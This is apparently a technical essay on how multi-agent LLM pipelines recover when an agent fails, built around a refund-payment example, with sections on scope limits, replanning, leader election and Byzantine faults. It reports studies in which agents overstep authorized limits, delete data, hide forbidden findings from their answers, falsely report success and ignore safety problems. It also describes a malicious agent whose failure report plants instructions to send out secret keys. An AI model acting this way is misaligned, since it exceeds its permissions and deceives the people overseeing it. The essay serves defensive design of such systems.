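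That instruction needs care where money is involved. For temporary errors, the model received guidance that a retry was expected to succeed, but the tests of delivery used tools that only read data. Woo and colleagues advise giving that guidance only for calls that are safe to repeat. For the gateway, these are lookups, and refunds that the payment service can recognise as repeats.

### Joint intentions and the duty to report

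Researchers studied similar problems decades before language models. In *On Acting Together*, Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990) asked what a team needs beyond members who each intend to do their part. In their example, driver A leads driver B home. If A realises he doesn't know the way, he has no reason to continue, and nothing in his intention stops him from speeding off without B. If B has car trouble and pulls over, A may assume that B has recognised the road and drive on.

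Their solution is a joint commitment. Two agents are jointly committed to a goal if they mutually believe they haven't reached it yet, mutually know that both want to reach it, and each keep a "weak goal" until they mutually believe that the goal is achieved, impossible or no longer relevant. An agent with a weak goal is in one of these states:

- It is still trying to achieve the goal.
- It has found that the goal is already achieved and is trying to make this known.
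- It has found that the goal is impossible and is trying to make this known.

A team member who finds the goal unreachable may stop working toward it but still has to tell the others. Cohen and Levesque argue in *Teamwork* (1991) that agents accept the overhead of joint activity because it lets them share the load in a way that withstands certain failures and misunderstandings.

This is a good rule for workers. If the payer finds that its password has expired, it has to report that it can't pay, not just end its turn. The coordinator then has to tell the bookkeeper and the notifier, which would otherwise keep waiting.

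The theory doesn't account for a crashed worker, which can't communicate. Levesque and colleagues assume for simplicity that the members can always agree on whether the goal is achieved or impossible. In a footnote, they mention that members could agree in advance on a date when the commitment expires, which is how a lease works in a pipeline.

### STEAM and the missing scout

*Towards Flexible Teamwork* (Tambe, 1997) implemented the theory in STEAM, a program that coordinated simulated helicopter pilots and other teams. In an earlier version of the helicopter simulation, without STEAM, a company waited while a scout flew ahead to check the battle position. The scout crashed into a hillside, and the others waited indefinitely for its report. On another run, all the helicopters except the scout were lost before arriving. The scout still checked the position and then waited for the others.

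STEAM describes how each team task depends on its members' roles. Some tasks need every role, and others need only one of several. One role can also depend on another. A rule such as "(A or B) and C" means that the task survives the loss of A or B alone but not the loss of C. When a member fails, STEAM uses these rules to work out whether the team task is now impossible. If a single failure has made it so, the failed role is critical and the team looks for a substitute:

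1. It identifies members that are capable of the role.
2. It rules out any whose current role is itself critical.
3. The substitute announces the change to the whole team.
4. The substitute drops its old duties that conflict with the new role.

If there is no suitable substitute, the team abandons the task together. For the helicopters, that means flying back to base.

The second step is easy to forget in an agent pipeline. The bookkeeper may look free while it waits for payments, but if it becomes the payer, no agent keeps the ledger. The first step needs more thought than it did for helicopters, because a language model will attempt almost any task in words. But the three surviving workers lack access to the payment service, so none of them qualifies. STEAM's rules would treat the payer as critical and find no substitute in the existing team. Unlike a helicopter company, a modern coordinator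 can start another payer.

Under STEAM, an agent also sends a message when the chance that the others don't already know the information, multiplied by the harm of their acting without it, is greater than the downside of sending it. A radio message could be risky for helicopters near an enemy, but a failure notice between agents uses only a few tokens. Since a missing notice can leave the whole pipeline waiting, a worker should nearly always report a failure.

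Tambe relied on people to write the role rules and on the members to notice a crash. Both are reasonable requirements for a refund pipeline with four workers, but they are harder to meet when a coordinator creates tasks as it goes. The coordinator could still mark each new task as essential or optional.

### A decision table

The table applies once the coordinator has withdrawn the failed agent's claim and worked out what that agent had done. Each row gives the first response and a fallback if that fails or there is no longer time for it.

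| Situation | First response | Next response |
|---|---|---|
| A brief outside fault, such as a rate limit, and a task that is safe to repeat | Wait, then retry the same agent once | Start a fresh copy |
| The agent is looping, confused or silent, but its tools work | Start a fresh copy with a handover note | Try a more capable agent, then ask a person |
| The task is beyond the agent's ability | Reassign it to a more capable agent that already has the access | Split the task into smaller parts |
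| A tool or service is down for everyone | Wait if time allows, or replan around it | Deliver a partial result |
| The input or instruction is wrong | Correct it and redo the work that used it | Ask the person who set the task |
| The failed task is optional | Finish without it and say what is missing | Do it later |
| An action may already have happened and can't be undone | Hold that item and continue with the rest | Ask a person to settle it |
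| The service has refused access | Stop | Ask a person |

The coordinator should do the work itself only if the task is small, it already has the access it needs, and the other workers don't need supervision in the meantime. If two rows apply, it should follow the more cautious one. For example, a rate limit is normally a reason to retry, but not if the interrupted action was a payment with an unknown outcome.

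### The 36 untouched refunds

Suppose it's 3 p.m. and the retailer has promised customers their money by 6 p.m.

The work is essential because each customer is owed a refund. Payments are hard to undo, but the payer never started on these 36 refunds, so a first attempt can't duplicate a payment. The uncertain 24th refund stays on hold. There is plenty of time for a 10-minute reassignment, but the problem can't wait until tomorrow.

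The coordinator still has to determine the nature of the fault. It has already contacted the payment service to ask about refund 24. If the service responded, it is working, and the second row of the table applies. The coordinator should then start a new payer with the same €200 limit, the handover note and the current fencing token, rather than resume the old payer. The old payer has the most context, but nobody knows why it stopped, and saving a few minutes isn't worth the risk when there are three hours left.

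The new payer should begin with refund 25 alone and wait for confirmation. If a bad order record or a faulty payment tool stopped the first payer, this will probably reveal the problem while leaving the status of only that refund uncertain. If refund 25 goes through, the new payer can work through the other 35. Meanwhile, the bookkeeper and the notifier can process the 23 refunds the service confirmed earlier.

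If the new payer also stops responding, the coordinator shouldn't start a third. Two payers failing in the same way suggests a fault in something they share, such as the tool, the instructions or the orders, and a third payer would have the same fault. The coordinator should hold any refund whose status is now uncertain and ask a person to look into the cause.

If the payment service didn't answer when the coordinator asked about refund 24, assigning a new payer wouldn't help yet. The gateway can keep checking with a harmless lookup at growing intervals. If the service still hasn't answered by 5 p.m., the coordinator should stop waiting and give a person the list of unpaid orders. That leaves an hour to find another way to pay customers or tell them their money will be late.

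## Keeping the replacement within the original task and permissions

The new payer has three hours to make 36 refunds and must leave one held refund alone. It could stall as the old payer did, or it could do more than the retailer asked. Scope creep after a failure takes three forms.

The replacement may do more than the original task called for. Suppose the new payer reads in the handover note that the refunds are late and adds €10 to each as an apology. Its access rights don't prevent this, because it is allowed to use the payment service and every payment stays under the €200 limit. Agents also go beyond their tasks when nothing has failed. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that many models treat permission for one limited change as permission to update linked items or notify more people.

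The replacement may also get access it doesn't need. If the coordinator picks the bookkeeper to finish the refunds and gives it the payer's password, one agent can both send money and edit the record of what it sent.

Or the coordinator may stop coordinating and do the work itself. It takes the payment password, starts working through the list, and doesn't notice that the notifier has stalled. No other agent is supervising the job, so nobody checks the coordinator's payments either.

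### Reassign the written task

The coordinator should pass on the original task in writing, including its limits. An agent given only the goal, "Make sure the customers get their money", could resend refund 24. The instruction "Pay these 36 orders the listed amounts, once each, and leave refund 24 alone" rules that out.

Written limits change what agents do. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents harmless requests and counted the runs in which an agent did something the user hadn't authorized. For example, some agents deleted the only backup of a set of production passwords when asked to tidy a folder. The researchers used 76 pairs of requests that differed only in whether the prompt included a statement of what the agent was allowed to do. Claude Code running GLM-4.6 overstepped in 17.1% of runs without the statement and in none with it. The difference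 shrank to 2.6 percentage points when the researchers varied the scenarios more widely, so the benefit depends heavily on the situation.

The written task should also tell the replacement to check the current state before acting. *ComplexMCP* (2026), a test of agents using large sets of tools, found that models consistently skipped this step. For example, they added items to a shopping cart and checked out without looking at what was already in it. A replacement payer that skipped the check could pay an order that its predecessor had already settled.

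Finally, the task instructions should tell the agent what to do if it can't finish. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models authorized security tests in which every permitted route was a dead end. Depending on the model, agents crossed the stated limits in an estimated 13% to 66% of runs. Stating the limits as formal rules instead of in a casual message didn't reliably help. These rates are an upper bound for ordinary work, where a permitted route usually exists. But a replacement payer reaches the same kind of dead end if the payment service refuses its requests. Its instructions should say that "access refused, 36 refunds unpaid" is an acceptable report.

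### Permissions that end with the task

An agent can ignore instructions, so the gateway should enforce the limits as well. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), from Google DeepMind, proposes that an agent delegating part of its task should pass on only the access that part requires, down to particular operations on particular records. For high-stakes work, the access should begin when the task needs it and end with the task. If an agent behaves suspiciously, the system should cancel its access and any access it has passed on. The framework is untested as a whole, but giving each program the least access it needs is long-standing practice in computer security.

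*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) gives the example of an owner who authorizes an agent to trade up to $50,000 between two set times. The authority expires automatically at the second time, and the owner can revoke it sooner.

The gateway should store the 36 order numbers with their exact amounts, accept one matching payment per order from the new payer, and refuse all its other requests. The permission should end at 6 p.m. or when the last payment is confirmed, whichever comes first. The gateway would then block the €10 apologies because their amounts wouldn't match. With only the €200 limit, the payer could send these customers up to €7,200, whatever their orders were worth.

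The coordinator should base the replacement's permissions on the task, not copy them from the failed payment agent. That agent may have gained access that the remaining refunds don't require, such as one-off permission to look up a customer's bank details. Giving the replacement the failed agent's password would also make it hard to tell from the logs which agent made a payment.

A replacement also should not combine the failed agent's permissions with its own. If the bookkeeper has to finish the refunds, it should lose permission to edit the ledger while it does so, and another agent should record the payments.

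### Approval for a wider plan

Suppose the payment service's refund function is broken, but a payer could send ordinary bank transfers instead. Bank transfers may be the best solution, but they are a different plan and need different access, so the retailer should decide whether to use them.

Tomašev and colleagues would let a coordinator automatically reassign work whose effects can be reversed. When an irreversible and critical task fails, they would require the job to stop or go to a person. Applied strictly, this rule would send every failed payment job to a person. The 36 untouched refunds are a reasonable exception, because the retailer has already approved each one and the new payer works under tighter limits than the old one.

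A request for approval also has to reach the user. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding systems, notes that Claude Code's coordinator starts workers with their permission prompts suppressed. If a worker can't ask the user, the gateway or the coordinator has to ask instead.

Having an agent ask before it continues may prevent a lot of overstepping. In tests by Qu and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs inside Claude Code under permissive settings, but in only 1.1% inside OpenHands, a coding agent that stops to ask whether it should continue. The two products differ in other ways, so the pause may not explain the whole gap.

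Tomašev and colleagues warn that people who get too many approval requests start approving them without reading. The gateway should therefore ask only when a plan goes beyond what the retailer has already approved. For the bank transfers, it should send one request that lists all 36 customers and the total.

### Checking the work against the original task

A replacement agent's claim to have finished is weak evidence that it did the task correctly. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) points out that coordinating software typically confirms that an agent followed the procedure and reached a declared end state, but not that its output is correct.

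The retailer's checker should compare the payment service's records with the original 60 orders. Each order should have at most one payment, and every payment should be for an order on the list and match its amount. The payer shouldn't do this check.

The checker also needs to look at what the agent tried to do. Caldwell and colleagues found 558 runs in which an agent crossed its limits. Checking the final answers caught only 227 of them, and a model reading the full logs flagged the other 331. In 46 of those 331, the agent had obtained the forbidden information but left it out of its answer. In the refund pipeline, the gateway's list of refused requests would show whether the payer had tried to send extra money, even if all the payments that went through were correct.

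### How Kaer keeps limits in place during replanning

Recovering from a failure can remove limits that applied when the job began. *Kaer* presents a replanning system that keeps them in place. A plan written before the job starts can't cover every agent or step that a failure might require. Designers can either write very loose rules in advance to allow for them all or have a model rewrite the rules after each failure.

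Rewriting is risky because the model relies on what the agents report. In the paper's example, a malicious coding agent reports a failure and tells the planner to run a script that sends secret access keys to an outside address. An honest but confused payment agent might do similar harm by reporting that the next agent should use the finance director's account.

Kaer prevents an agent's failure report from dictating the new plan:

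1. The user submits the task with a list of permitted capabilities, such as reading files or running code.
2. A language model, the planner, divides the task into steps and assigns each step to one agent. The coordinating software rejects any plan that uses capabilities outside the user's list or sends an agent's output to an agent that may not receive it.
3. A gateway blocks every tool call outside the current step's permissions, including any call an agent makes after its step has ended.
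4. An agent that fails chooses from 12 fixed reasons, such as "access denied" or "information not found". The gateway records a thirteenth if the agent never reports back. The planner sees these reasons but none of the agent's own text.
5. The planner can rerun a step, change its instructions, permissions or agent, add or remove a step, or change which earlier results a step uses. It can't alter completed steps.
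6. The software checks the new plan against the original rules. If the plan needs a capability outside the user's list, the user has to approve it for that step and that agent.

If the planner then gives the step to a different agent, the approval doesn't carry over. The replacement doesn't receive the failed agent's progress reports either, which keeps out planted instructions but loses useful findings. A handover note like the new payer's would preserve some of those findings.

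The researchers tested Kaer on 14 simulated tasks that each required a change of plan, using a team of six kinds of agent. They ran every task five times with honest agents. In another 820 runs, the agent that reads files was malicious and pursued one of 14 goals, such as deleting data or ending the task early. They compared Kaer with Magentic-One, whose coordinator replans freely, and with ControlValve, which fixes its security rules before the task starts. The first figure in each cell is the share of tasks completed with honest agents, and the second is the share of attacks that failed.

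| System | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaer | 64% / 92% | 66% / 88% | 41% / 80% |
| Kaer with failure reports in free text | 74% / 76% | 60% / 76% | 51% / 72% |
| Magentic-One | 91% / 35% | 79% / 48% | 84% / 50% |
| ControlValve | 54% / 70% | 34% / 80% | 54% / 79% |

Kaer blocked the most attacks with every model, but it completed fewer tasks than Magentic-One. With Sol, most of the gap came from tasks that required the agents to discover something along the way. An agent that finds a missing file can't report its location to Kaer's planner, because none of the fixed reasons includes a location. On the five tasks in which an agent or tool was unreliable, Kaer completed 23 of 25 runs with Sol, and Magentic-One completed 24. Strict limits therefore barely reduced the number of runs completed with Sol in the cases most like a failed payer. With DeepSeek,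 however, Kaer completed 11 of the 25 runs and Magentic-One completed 21.

Kaer was also weak against silent failures. With Sol, the malicious agent skipped its work and reported success without being caught in 34% of attempts. This never worked against Magentic-One, whose coordinator reads every reply. The researchers then added a model that checks each output against its instructions. When the attacker always reported success, the check raised the share of failed attacks from about 87% to 96.8% on both GPT models, with little change in tasks completed. With DeepSeek, completed runs rose from 29 to 38 out of 70.

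The gateway checks which tool an agent calls but not what it asks the tool to do. A payer with permission to issue refunds could still send the wrong amount, so the retailer would also need its own list of orders and amounts. Kaer also runs only one step at a time. The tests measured attacks by a malicious agent, not how often an honest replacement exceeds its task.

### When every agent keeps to its own part

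When boundaries are strict, agents may all ignore a problem that falls between two tasks. The new payer might notice that three customers share a bank account, decide that fraud is the checker's job, and pay them.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) studied this in teams of Claude models. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose. The study compared a single agent with a team in which a project manager led eight coders, each responsible for one part of the program.

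With Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest model tested, the team's programs had a sepsis detection rate about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, and 5 or less for the other two models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A model's safety when it works alone is therefore a poor predictor of how a team of its copies will behave.

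The researchers attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. They used a model to check the logs for whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, noticed that it was missing sick patients, and tried to fix it. Teams tested less often and found fewer problems. When they found one, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away, or say that another agent should fix it. On the sepsis task, a single agent scored 24 points higher than a team on average. Adjusting for testing, discovery and attempted fixes reduced that difference to 4 points. The researchers didn't assign these behaviours at random, so the adjustment can't prove cause. On the news task, it explained only 16% of the gap.

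They also tried several remedies. These are the average gains in safety score over an ordinary team, in percentage points, with the single agent for comparison:

| Arrangement | Sepsis task | News task |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Team with a named safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Team with a written safety specification | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Team with both the lead and the specification | 31.8 | 8.5 |

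The most reliable approach was for the manager to both name one coder as responsible for the safety of the whole program and write a document defining safe behaviour. Naming a lead alone made little difference on the news task, and the group chat's gain on the sepsis task could be due to chance. Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. Neither did telling every coder to take personal responsibility or requiring coders to report concerns to the manager.

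No agent failed in these experiments, and all the models were Claude. The results are still relevant to failures, because a takeover adds a handoff where a problem can end up being neither agent's responsibility. The retailer could make one agent responsible for ensuring that the right customers receive the right amounts, and publish a short specification: one payment per order, no payments sent while on hold, and no confirmation email sent before the payment.

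The safety lead in the experiment could edit any file, which is much more access than a replacement should have. For refunds, the lead should be able to read the orders, payments and ledger and to pause payments, but not to make them. The researchers didn't test a lead with such limited permissions, so the refund version might work less well.

Their project manager had no tools for writing or editing files, a simple way to keep a coordinator from taking over the coding. It could still run shell commands, so the restriction was incomplete. The refund coordinator could similarly have no payment password. Tomašev and colleagues allow an agent to do a task itself when the task is so short, predictable and unimportant that delegating it isn't worth the effort, but paying 36 customers doesn't meet that standard.

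### Does reassignment cause scope creep?

The claim that reassignment causes scope creep rests on indirect evidence, because no published experiment seems to have stopped one agent on purpose and counted the other agents' out-of-scope actions. Researchers have caused failures deliberately, but to measure other things. Zhou and colleagues tested whether the pipeline tolerated the fault and whether it failed silently, and Zhang and colleagues tested whether the logs showed what had gone wrong.

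The closest real-world case is in *Agent Mesh* (Shaikh, Bombarde and Pathak, 2026), which examined 147 incidents on a platform where agents write, test and repair software. When a test failed, the recovery software reopened every component associated with the tested feature, whether or not it had caused the problem. In one incident, two components were at fault, but the software activated the agents for five. The three agents with nothing to fix changed working code and broke it.

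Here, recovery harmed work that the original fault hadn't affected. But those three agents were following the software's instructions. The mistake was in the assignment, so better-behaved agents might not have prevented it. The platform's own team diagnosed the incidents, and the paper doesn't estimate how often recovery goes wrong this way.

The experiments on single agents suggest two ways reassignment could make overstepping more likely. If the handover leaves out the original limits, the replacement has to guess them, as in the tests by Qu and colleagues. If the first agent stopped because the permitted route was blocked, the replacement meets the same obstacle with less time left, a situation similar to the dead ends in *ScopeBench*. Stronger models don't necessarily cope better with that pressure, though some do. Caldwell and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.8 was more capable than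 Sonnet 4.6 and stayed within its limits in 70% of runs, compared with 34% for Sonnet.

There is also evidence that failure makes agents do too little. *ComplexMCP* reports that some models, especially GPT-5, gave up on a task after a temporary tool error. Coordinators have left failed workers' tasks undone, and Cursor's agents avoided difficult work. The teams that Srinivasan and colleagues studied let serious problems pass because fixing them was outside their assigned parts.

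A replacement agent with the same written task, the same tools and a clear way to report failure has little reason to go further than its predecessor, so reassignment alone probably isn't the main reason replacements exceed their task or permissions. The risk rises when the takeover changes one of those conditions, but nobody has measured by how much.

### When limits are too tight

Limits that are too strict can make a task impossible. Shaikh and colleagues recorded 12 incidents in which the platform's own controls blocked correct work. In the worst incident, the software had misdiagnosed the fault and restricted the repairing agent to reading and writing the wrong files, so it couldn't open the file that contained the bug. The agent used 107 turns without making an accepted change.

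The limit was wrong, so a second agent would have failed too. If a replacement receives the same refusal two or three times, the coordinator should consider whether the limit is wrong before it blames the agent.

That incident also suggests giving the replacement broader permission to read than to make changes. The new payer should be able to look up the payment history of all 60 orders, including refund 24, but pay only 36 of them. If it could see only those 36, it couldn't notice that one of them duplicates an earlier refund. It still doesn't need access to the customers' home addresses or other purchases.

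The platform let agents appeal a restriction, but the process failed at least once. An agent identified the real fault, and the appeal mechanism accepted the diagnosis but attached it to the wrong file, which blocked every remaining repair. For payments, an appeal should go to a person, and the work should pause until that person answers.

### What to tell the user

The final report should begin with whatever remains undone or uncertain. If the new payer succeeds, the retailer might receive this:

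> We have paid 59 of the 60 refunds. The payment service can't yet confirm whether the refund for order 8124 went through. Please don't pay this customer again until the finance team has checked, which it will do by noon tomorrow. The first payment agent stopped responding after it sent that refund, and we don't know why. A second agent paid the remaining 36 orders. It could pay only those orders, and its access has ended.

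Reporting "59 of 60 refunds completed" would be accurate, but an employee might assume that the last customer is still owed money and send it again.

The retailer should also learn about any change to the plan or to an agent's permissions, any request the gateway refused, and any check that didn't run. If the checker had failed before reaching the last ten orders, the report should list those ten, even if their refunds went through.

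As in the handover note, the numbers should come from the action log and the payment service. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examined 95 failed multi-agent runs and found that the logs usually contained evidence that could have been used to stop the failure. The problem was detected in only a third of the runs, and no response removed the error. The agents can still explain what the records don't show. Kaer's progress reports are a good model for these explanations. In them, a failed agent lists the facts it established and their sources, what it ruled out, and where it stopped.

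Tomašev and colleagues recommend a permanent record of which agent delegated what to which agent. The retailer won't want to read it after every job, but the report should link to it. If customer 24 complains next week, an employee can find out which agent sent the refund, when it stopped, and who took responsibility for checking the payment.

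## When the coordinator itself fails

Suppose the retailer's coordinator crashes at 3:20 p.m., when the new payer is halfway through its 36 refunds. The payer continues because it already has its list and access. But nobody reads its report, so the bookkeeper and the notifier receive no notice of the new payments. If the payer stalls at refund 50, no agent is left to replace it.

A second coordinator could take over, but the first may only be slow or cut off from the network. When it comes back, both act as coordinator, which engineers call split brain. Each detects a payer it didn't start, withdraws that payer's claim and starts its own. Fencing tokens alone can't resolve this, because each coordinator is authorized to issue new ones.

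### One coordinator that restarts

The simplest remedy is to have only one coordinator and make it easy to restart. The coordinator keeps the task list, the assignments, the current tokens and the handover notes in a database, and an ordinary program restarts it when it fails.

AWS's *Multi-agent orchestration*, a guide for cloud customers, ranks pipelines on a five-level scale. A lone coordinator that holds its state in memory is typical of the lowest level, because if it fails, the pipeline loses track of the job and every agent is disrupted at once. At the third level, the pipeline keeps the job's state in durable storage. At the fourth, workers can finish tasks already under way if the coordinator is briefly down. AWS recommends its own products for each step, but a small pipeline can get most of the benefit from any reliable database.

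A restarted coordinator is in much the same position as a replacement worker, and it should look before it acts:

1. It takes a new coordinator number from the database, and the database and the gateway then refuse instructions that carry an older number.
2. It reads the task list and the action log.
3. It finds out which workers are still running and collects any reports they sent in the meantime.
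4. Only then does it assign or reassign anything.

If the coordinator skips the third step, it may start another payer alongside one already working normally. A coordinator that is itself a language model might also restart with a different plan, so it should treat the assignments in the database as settled unless it finds a reason to change them.

This is enough for the retailer, because customers expect their money by 6 p.m. and a few minutes without a coordinator do no harm. The restarting program should run on the same machine, where it can make sure the old process has stopped before it starts a new one. It should also stop after two or three restarts and alert a person, since a coordinator that crashes on a corrupt order will crash on it again.

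Restarting the coordinator isn't enough if its machine may disappear or the job can't wait for a repair. The company then needs standby coordinators on other machines and a rule for which one takes over.

### Raft and majority votes

The usual rule for choosing a new coordinator is a majority vote. *In Search of an Understandable Consensus Algorithm* (Ongaro and Ousterhout, 2014) presents Raft, a method designed to be easier to understand than Paxos, the standard method at the time. Of 43 students who were taught both, 33 did better on the questions about Raft than on those about Paxos.

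A Raft cluster is a group of servers, typically five, that keep identical copies of a log. One server is the leader and adds new entries. It also sends the others regular messages to show that it is still running. An election works like this:

1. Each of the other servers has a timer of random length. If a server's timer runs out before it hears from the leader, it becomes a candidate.
2. The candidate starts a new term, which is a period with a number one higher than the last. It votes for itself and asks the others for their votes.
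3. Each server votes for only one candidate per term and saves its vote to disk before replying. It refuses any candidate whose log is less up to date than its own.
4. A candidate with votes from a majority becomes the leader for that term. If the vote splits and nobody wins, the timers run out again and a new term begins.
5. A leader that receives a message with a higher term number steps down.

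With five servers a majority is three, so the cluster still works after any two have failed. Two leaders in the same term would need six votes, and there are only five. Adding a server doesn't always help, because a cluster of four also needs three votes and can lose only one server, the same as a cluster of three.

If the network splits the five servers into groups of three and two, the smaller group can't elect a leader. An old leader in that group may continue to act as leader, but it can't complete a log entry, because a majority of the servers has to store each one. It could still send an instruction to a system outside the cluster, such as the retailer's gateway. The gateway should therefore check the term number, which can also serve as the coordinator number in the restart procedure.

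The voters don't have to be coordinators or other agents. Ongaro and Ousterhout note that large systems with a single leader usually leave the election to a separate service, such as Google's Chubby or the open-source ZooKeeper. A retailer with one coordinator and one standby could have the two compete for a lease from such a service.

One agent at a time should make the coordinator's decisions, and the cluster should store them. Running five copies of a language model as the cluster would not make sense. Raft keeps its servers identical by having each run the same predictable program on the same log, but five copies of a model could read the same log and write five different plans. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) goes further and calls the classical assumptions fundamentally incompatible with language-model agents.

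### Why an election needs a timer

Raft uses timers to guess whether the leader is dead, and any system has to guess somehow. *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) considers a group whose members and messages can be arbitrarily slow. It proves that no procedure can guarantee that such a group will reach a decision if even one member might die without warning, even if the network delivers every message correctly and exactly once.

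The other members can't tell whether a silent member is dead or just slow. If they wait for it, they may wait forever, and if they go ahead, it may turn out to be alive and to have decided differently.

The proof first shows that some starting position leaves the outcome open. Otherwise there would be two starting positions that differ in one member's vote and always lead to opposite decisions. If that member crashed at once, the others couldn't tell the two positions apart, so they would decide the same way in both, which is a contradiction. The proof then shows that from any open position, the oldest waiting message can arrive at a moment that leaves the outcome open. Repeating this forever gives a run in which every message arrives and no member decides.

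Fischer and colleagues said that this doesn't make agreement impossible in practice. Their proof assumes no usable clocks, which rules out timeouts, but real systems have clocks. Raft uses them only to decide when to hold an election. If a timer runs out too early, the cluster may replace a healthy leader and lose a little time, but it still can't elect two leaders in one term. Tied votes could in theory go on forever, but the random timers make a long series of ties very unlikely.

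If the coordinator is a language model, the timer should apply to the program that runs the model, because a short timer on the model itself would cause the system to replace it when it was busiest. The program could keep running normally while the model is stuck, so the model also needs its own, much longer deadline for making progress.

### GitHub's 43-second break

GitHub's *October 21 post-incident analysis* (2018) describes how the code-hosting company suffered a day of disruption even though its leader election worked.

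GitHub kept information such as issues and pull requests in groups of MySQL databases. In each group, one database, the primary, accepted changes and the others copied them. A program called Orchestrator chose the primaries. Its instances ran in several places and used Raft to elect a leader.

At 22:52 UTC on October 21, engineers replacing faulty optical equipment cut the connection between GitHub's East Coast network hub and its main East Coast data centre. During the 43 seconds before the connection was restored, the Orchestrator servers on the West Coast and in an East Coast public cloud formed a majority without the main data centre and began moving the primaries to the West Coast. When the connection returned, GitHub's applications started sending their changes there.

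But the East Coast databases held a few seconds of changes that the West Coast had never received, including 954 in one of the busiest database groups. Each coast now had data the other lacked, so GitHub couldn't simply switch back.

The engineers had to choose between losing data and running a badly degraded site. By then, the West Coast databases had accepted more than 30 minutes of new changes, and GitHub decided to keep them. This made the site unusable for many people, because applications on the East Coast had to send most of their database calls across the country. GitHub also paused notifications to other companies' software and stopped building the websites it hosts.

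Restoring the backups took hours because they were several terabytes in size and stored elsewhere. The primaries were back on the East Coast after about 12 hours, but dozens of copies were still hours behind, and users in Europe and America were starting their day and adding new changes. GitHub then had to work through more than five million delayed notifications, about 200,000 of which had expired and been dropped. The disruption lasted 24 hours and 11 minutes, about 2,000 times as long as the break. When GitHub published its analysis, staff were still reconciling the stranded East Coast changes.

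Raft worked as intended in this incident. A majority chose the leader, and the analysis doesn't report two competing Orchestrators. But Raft only handled choosing the leader. The databases copied their data separately, and the copies were a few seconds behind at the switch.

The same thing could happen in the refund pipeline. Suppose a standby coordinator takes over using a copy of the action log that is five seconds old, and the payer sent three refunds in those five seconds. Those orders are still marked unpaid in the copy, so the standby has the payer refund them again, which could cost up to €600 if the payment service doesn't detect repeats. The gateway should therefore send a refund only after a majority of the log's copies have stored its entry. In Raft, any new leader is then guaranteed to have that entry.

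The outage is also a reason to wait before replacing a coordinator that seems to have failed. GitHub would have been better off if Orchestrator had done nothing for a minute. A company with millions of users can't always wait, but a retailer with three hours left could easily require that the coordinator be unresponsive for five minutes before a standby takes over.

A standby also has to be able to do the job from where it runs. GitHub's applications couldn't work properly with a primary on the other coast, so the company planned to stop Orchestrator from moving primaries between regions. Similarly, a standby coordinator that can't reach the gateway can't take over, even if it was elected correctly.

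Two years later, GitHub did get a second leader when it added new ZooKeeper servers too quickly during routine upgrades and they elected their own (GitHub, 2020). The incident lasted two and a half hours. Requiring a majority protects against rival leaders only if all the servers agree on who the voters are. Raft has a procedure for changing the membership that requires the old and new majorities to overlap. A pipeline that frequently starts and stops agents should keep them off the list of voters.

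### Agreeing on a wrong answer

Raft assumes that a server fails by stopping. If a coordinator misreads the handover note and records "resend refund 24", a majority of servers will store the same wrong instruction, and the customer will get the money twice.

*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) describes this as one of the places where the comparison with distributed computing breaks down. Traditional theory usually assumes well-defined types of failure, while a language model can fail by sending a message whose meaning is wrong.

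The closest classical idea is the Byzantine fault, in which a faulty member can do anything, including telling different members different things. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) restates the classical result that a group that has to agree by exchanging messages needs at least 3*f* + 1 members to tolerate *f* faulty ones.

Three members can't reliably agree if even one of them sends false messages. Suppose A receives "pay" directly from B, and C then reports that B said "hold". Either B sent them different messages or C misreported B's message, and A can't tell which. A report from a fourth member can break the tie.

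| Members | Crashed members the group can tolerate | Byzantine members the group can tolerate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 |
| 7 | 3 | 2 |
| 10 | 4 | 3 |

A pipeline may get by with fewer members if a trusted program collects and counts their answers. Nobody can then give different members conflicting information, and 2*f* + 1 answers are enough for the correct ones to outnumber *f* wrong ones. Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *The Six Sigma Agent*, a design from the agent company Lyzr. They send the same small task to several models and accept the most common answer. They calculate that if each model is wrong 5% of the time, a majority of five is wrong only 0.11% of the time.

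That calculation assumes the errors are independent, which is doubtful for language models. Patel and colleagues justify this assumption by using different random seeds and temperatures and by mixing models from different companies. Changing the seed does not prevent mistakes caused by the question itself, such as when five copies of a model all read a smudged "10.5K" as "105K".

Suppose each model is still wrong 5% of the time, but on 2% of tasks something in the input misleads all of them in the same way. A majority of five is then wrong about 2.03% of the time, more than 17 times the rate with independent errors. Adding more models can't bring the error rate below 2%.

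The bound on Byzantine faults has the same weakness. A group of seven tolerates two faulty members, but if all seven run the same model, they can all make the same mistake. Using models from different companies should help, as long as they haven't all learned the same mistake from similar training data. For the refunds, checking the original order is far better than taking another vote, because the order's amount doesn't depend on any model's reading.

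### Six faulty agents out of seven

One study appears to show language-model agents far exceeding the classical Byzantine bound, which allows at most two faulty members in a group of seven. In *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (November 2025), Zheng, Chen and colleagues connected seven agents in networks of different shapes and made as many as six of them faulty. The agents answered questions, then revised their answers after seeing their neighbours'.

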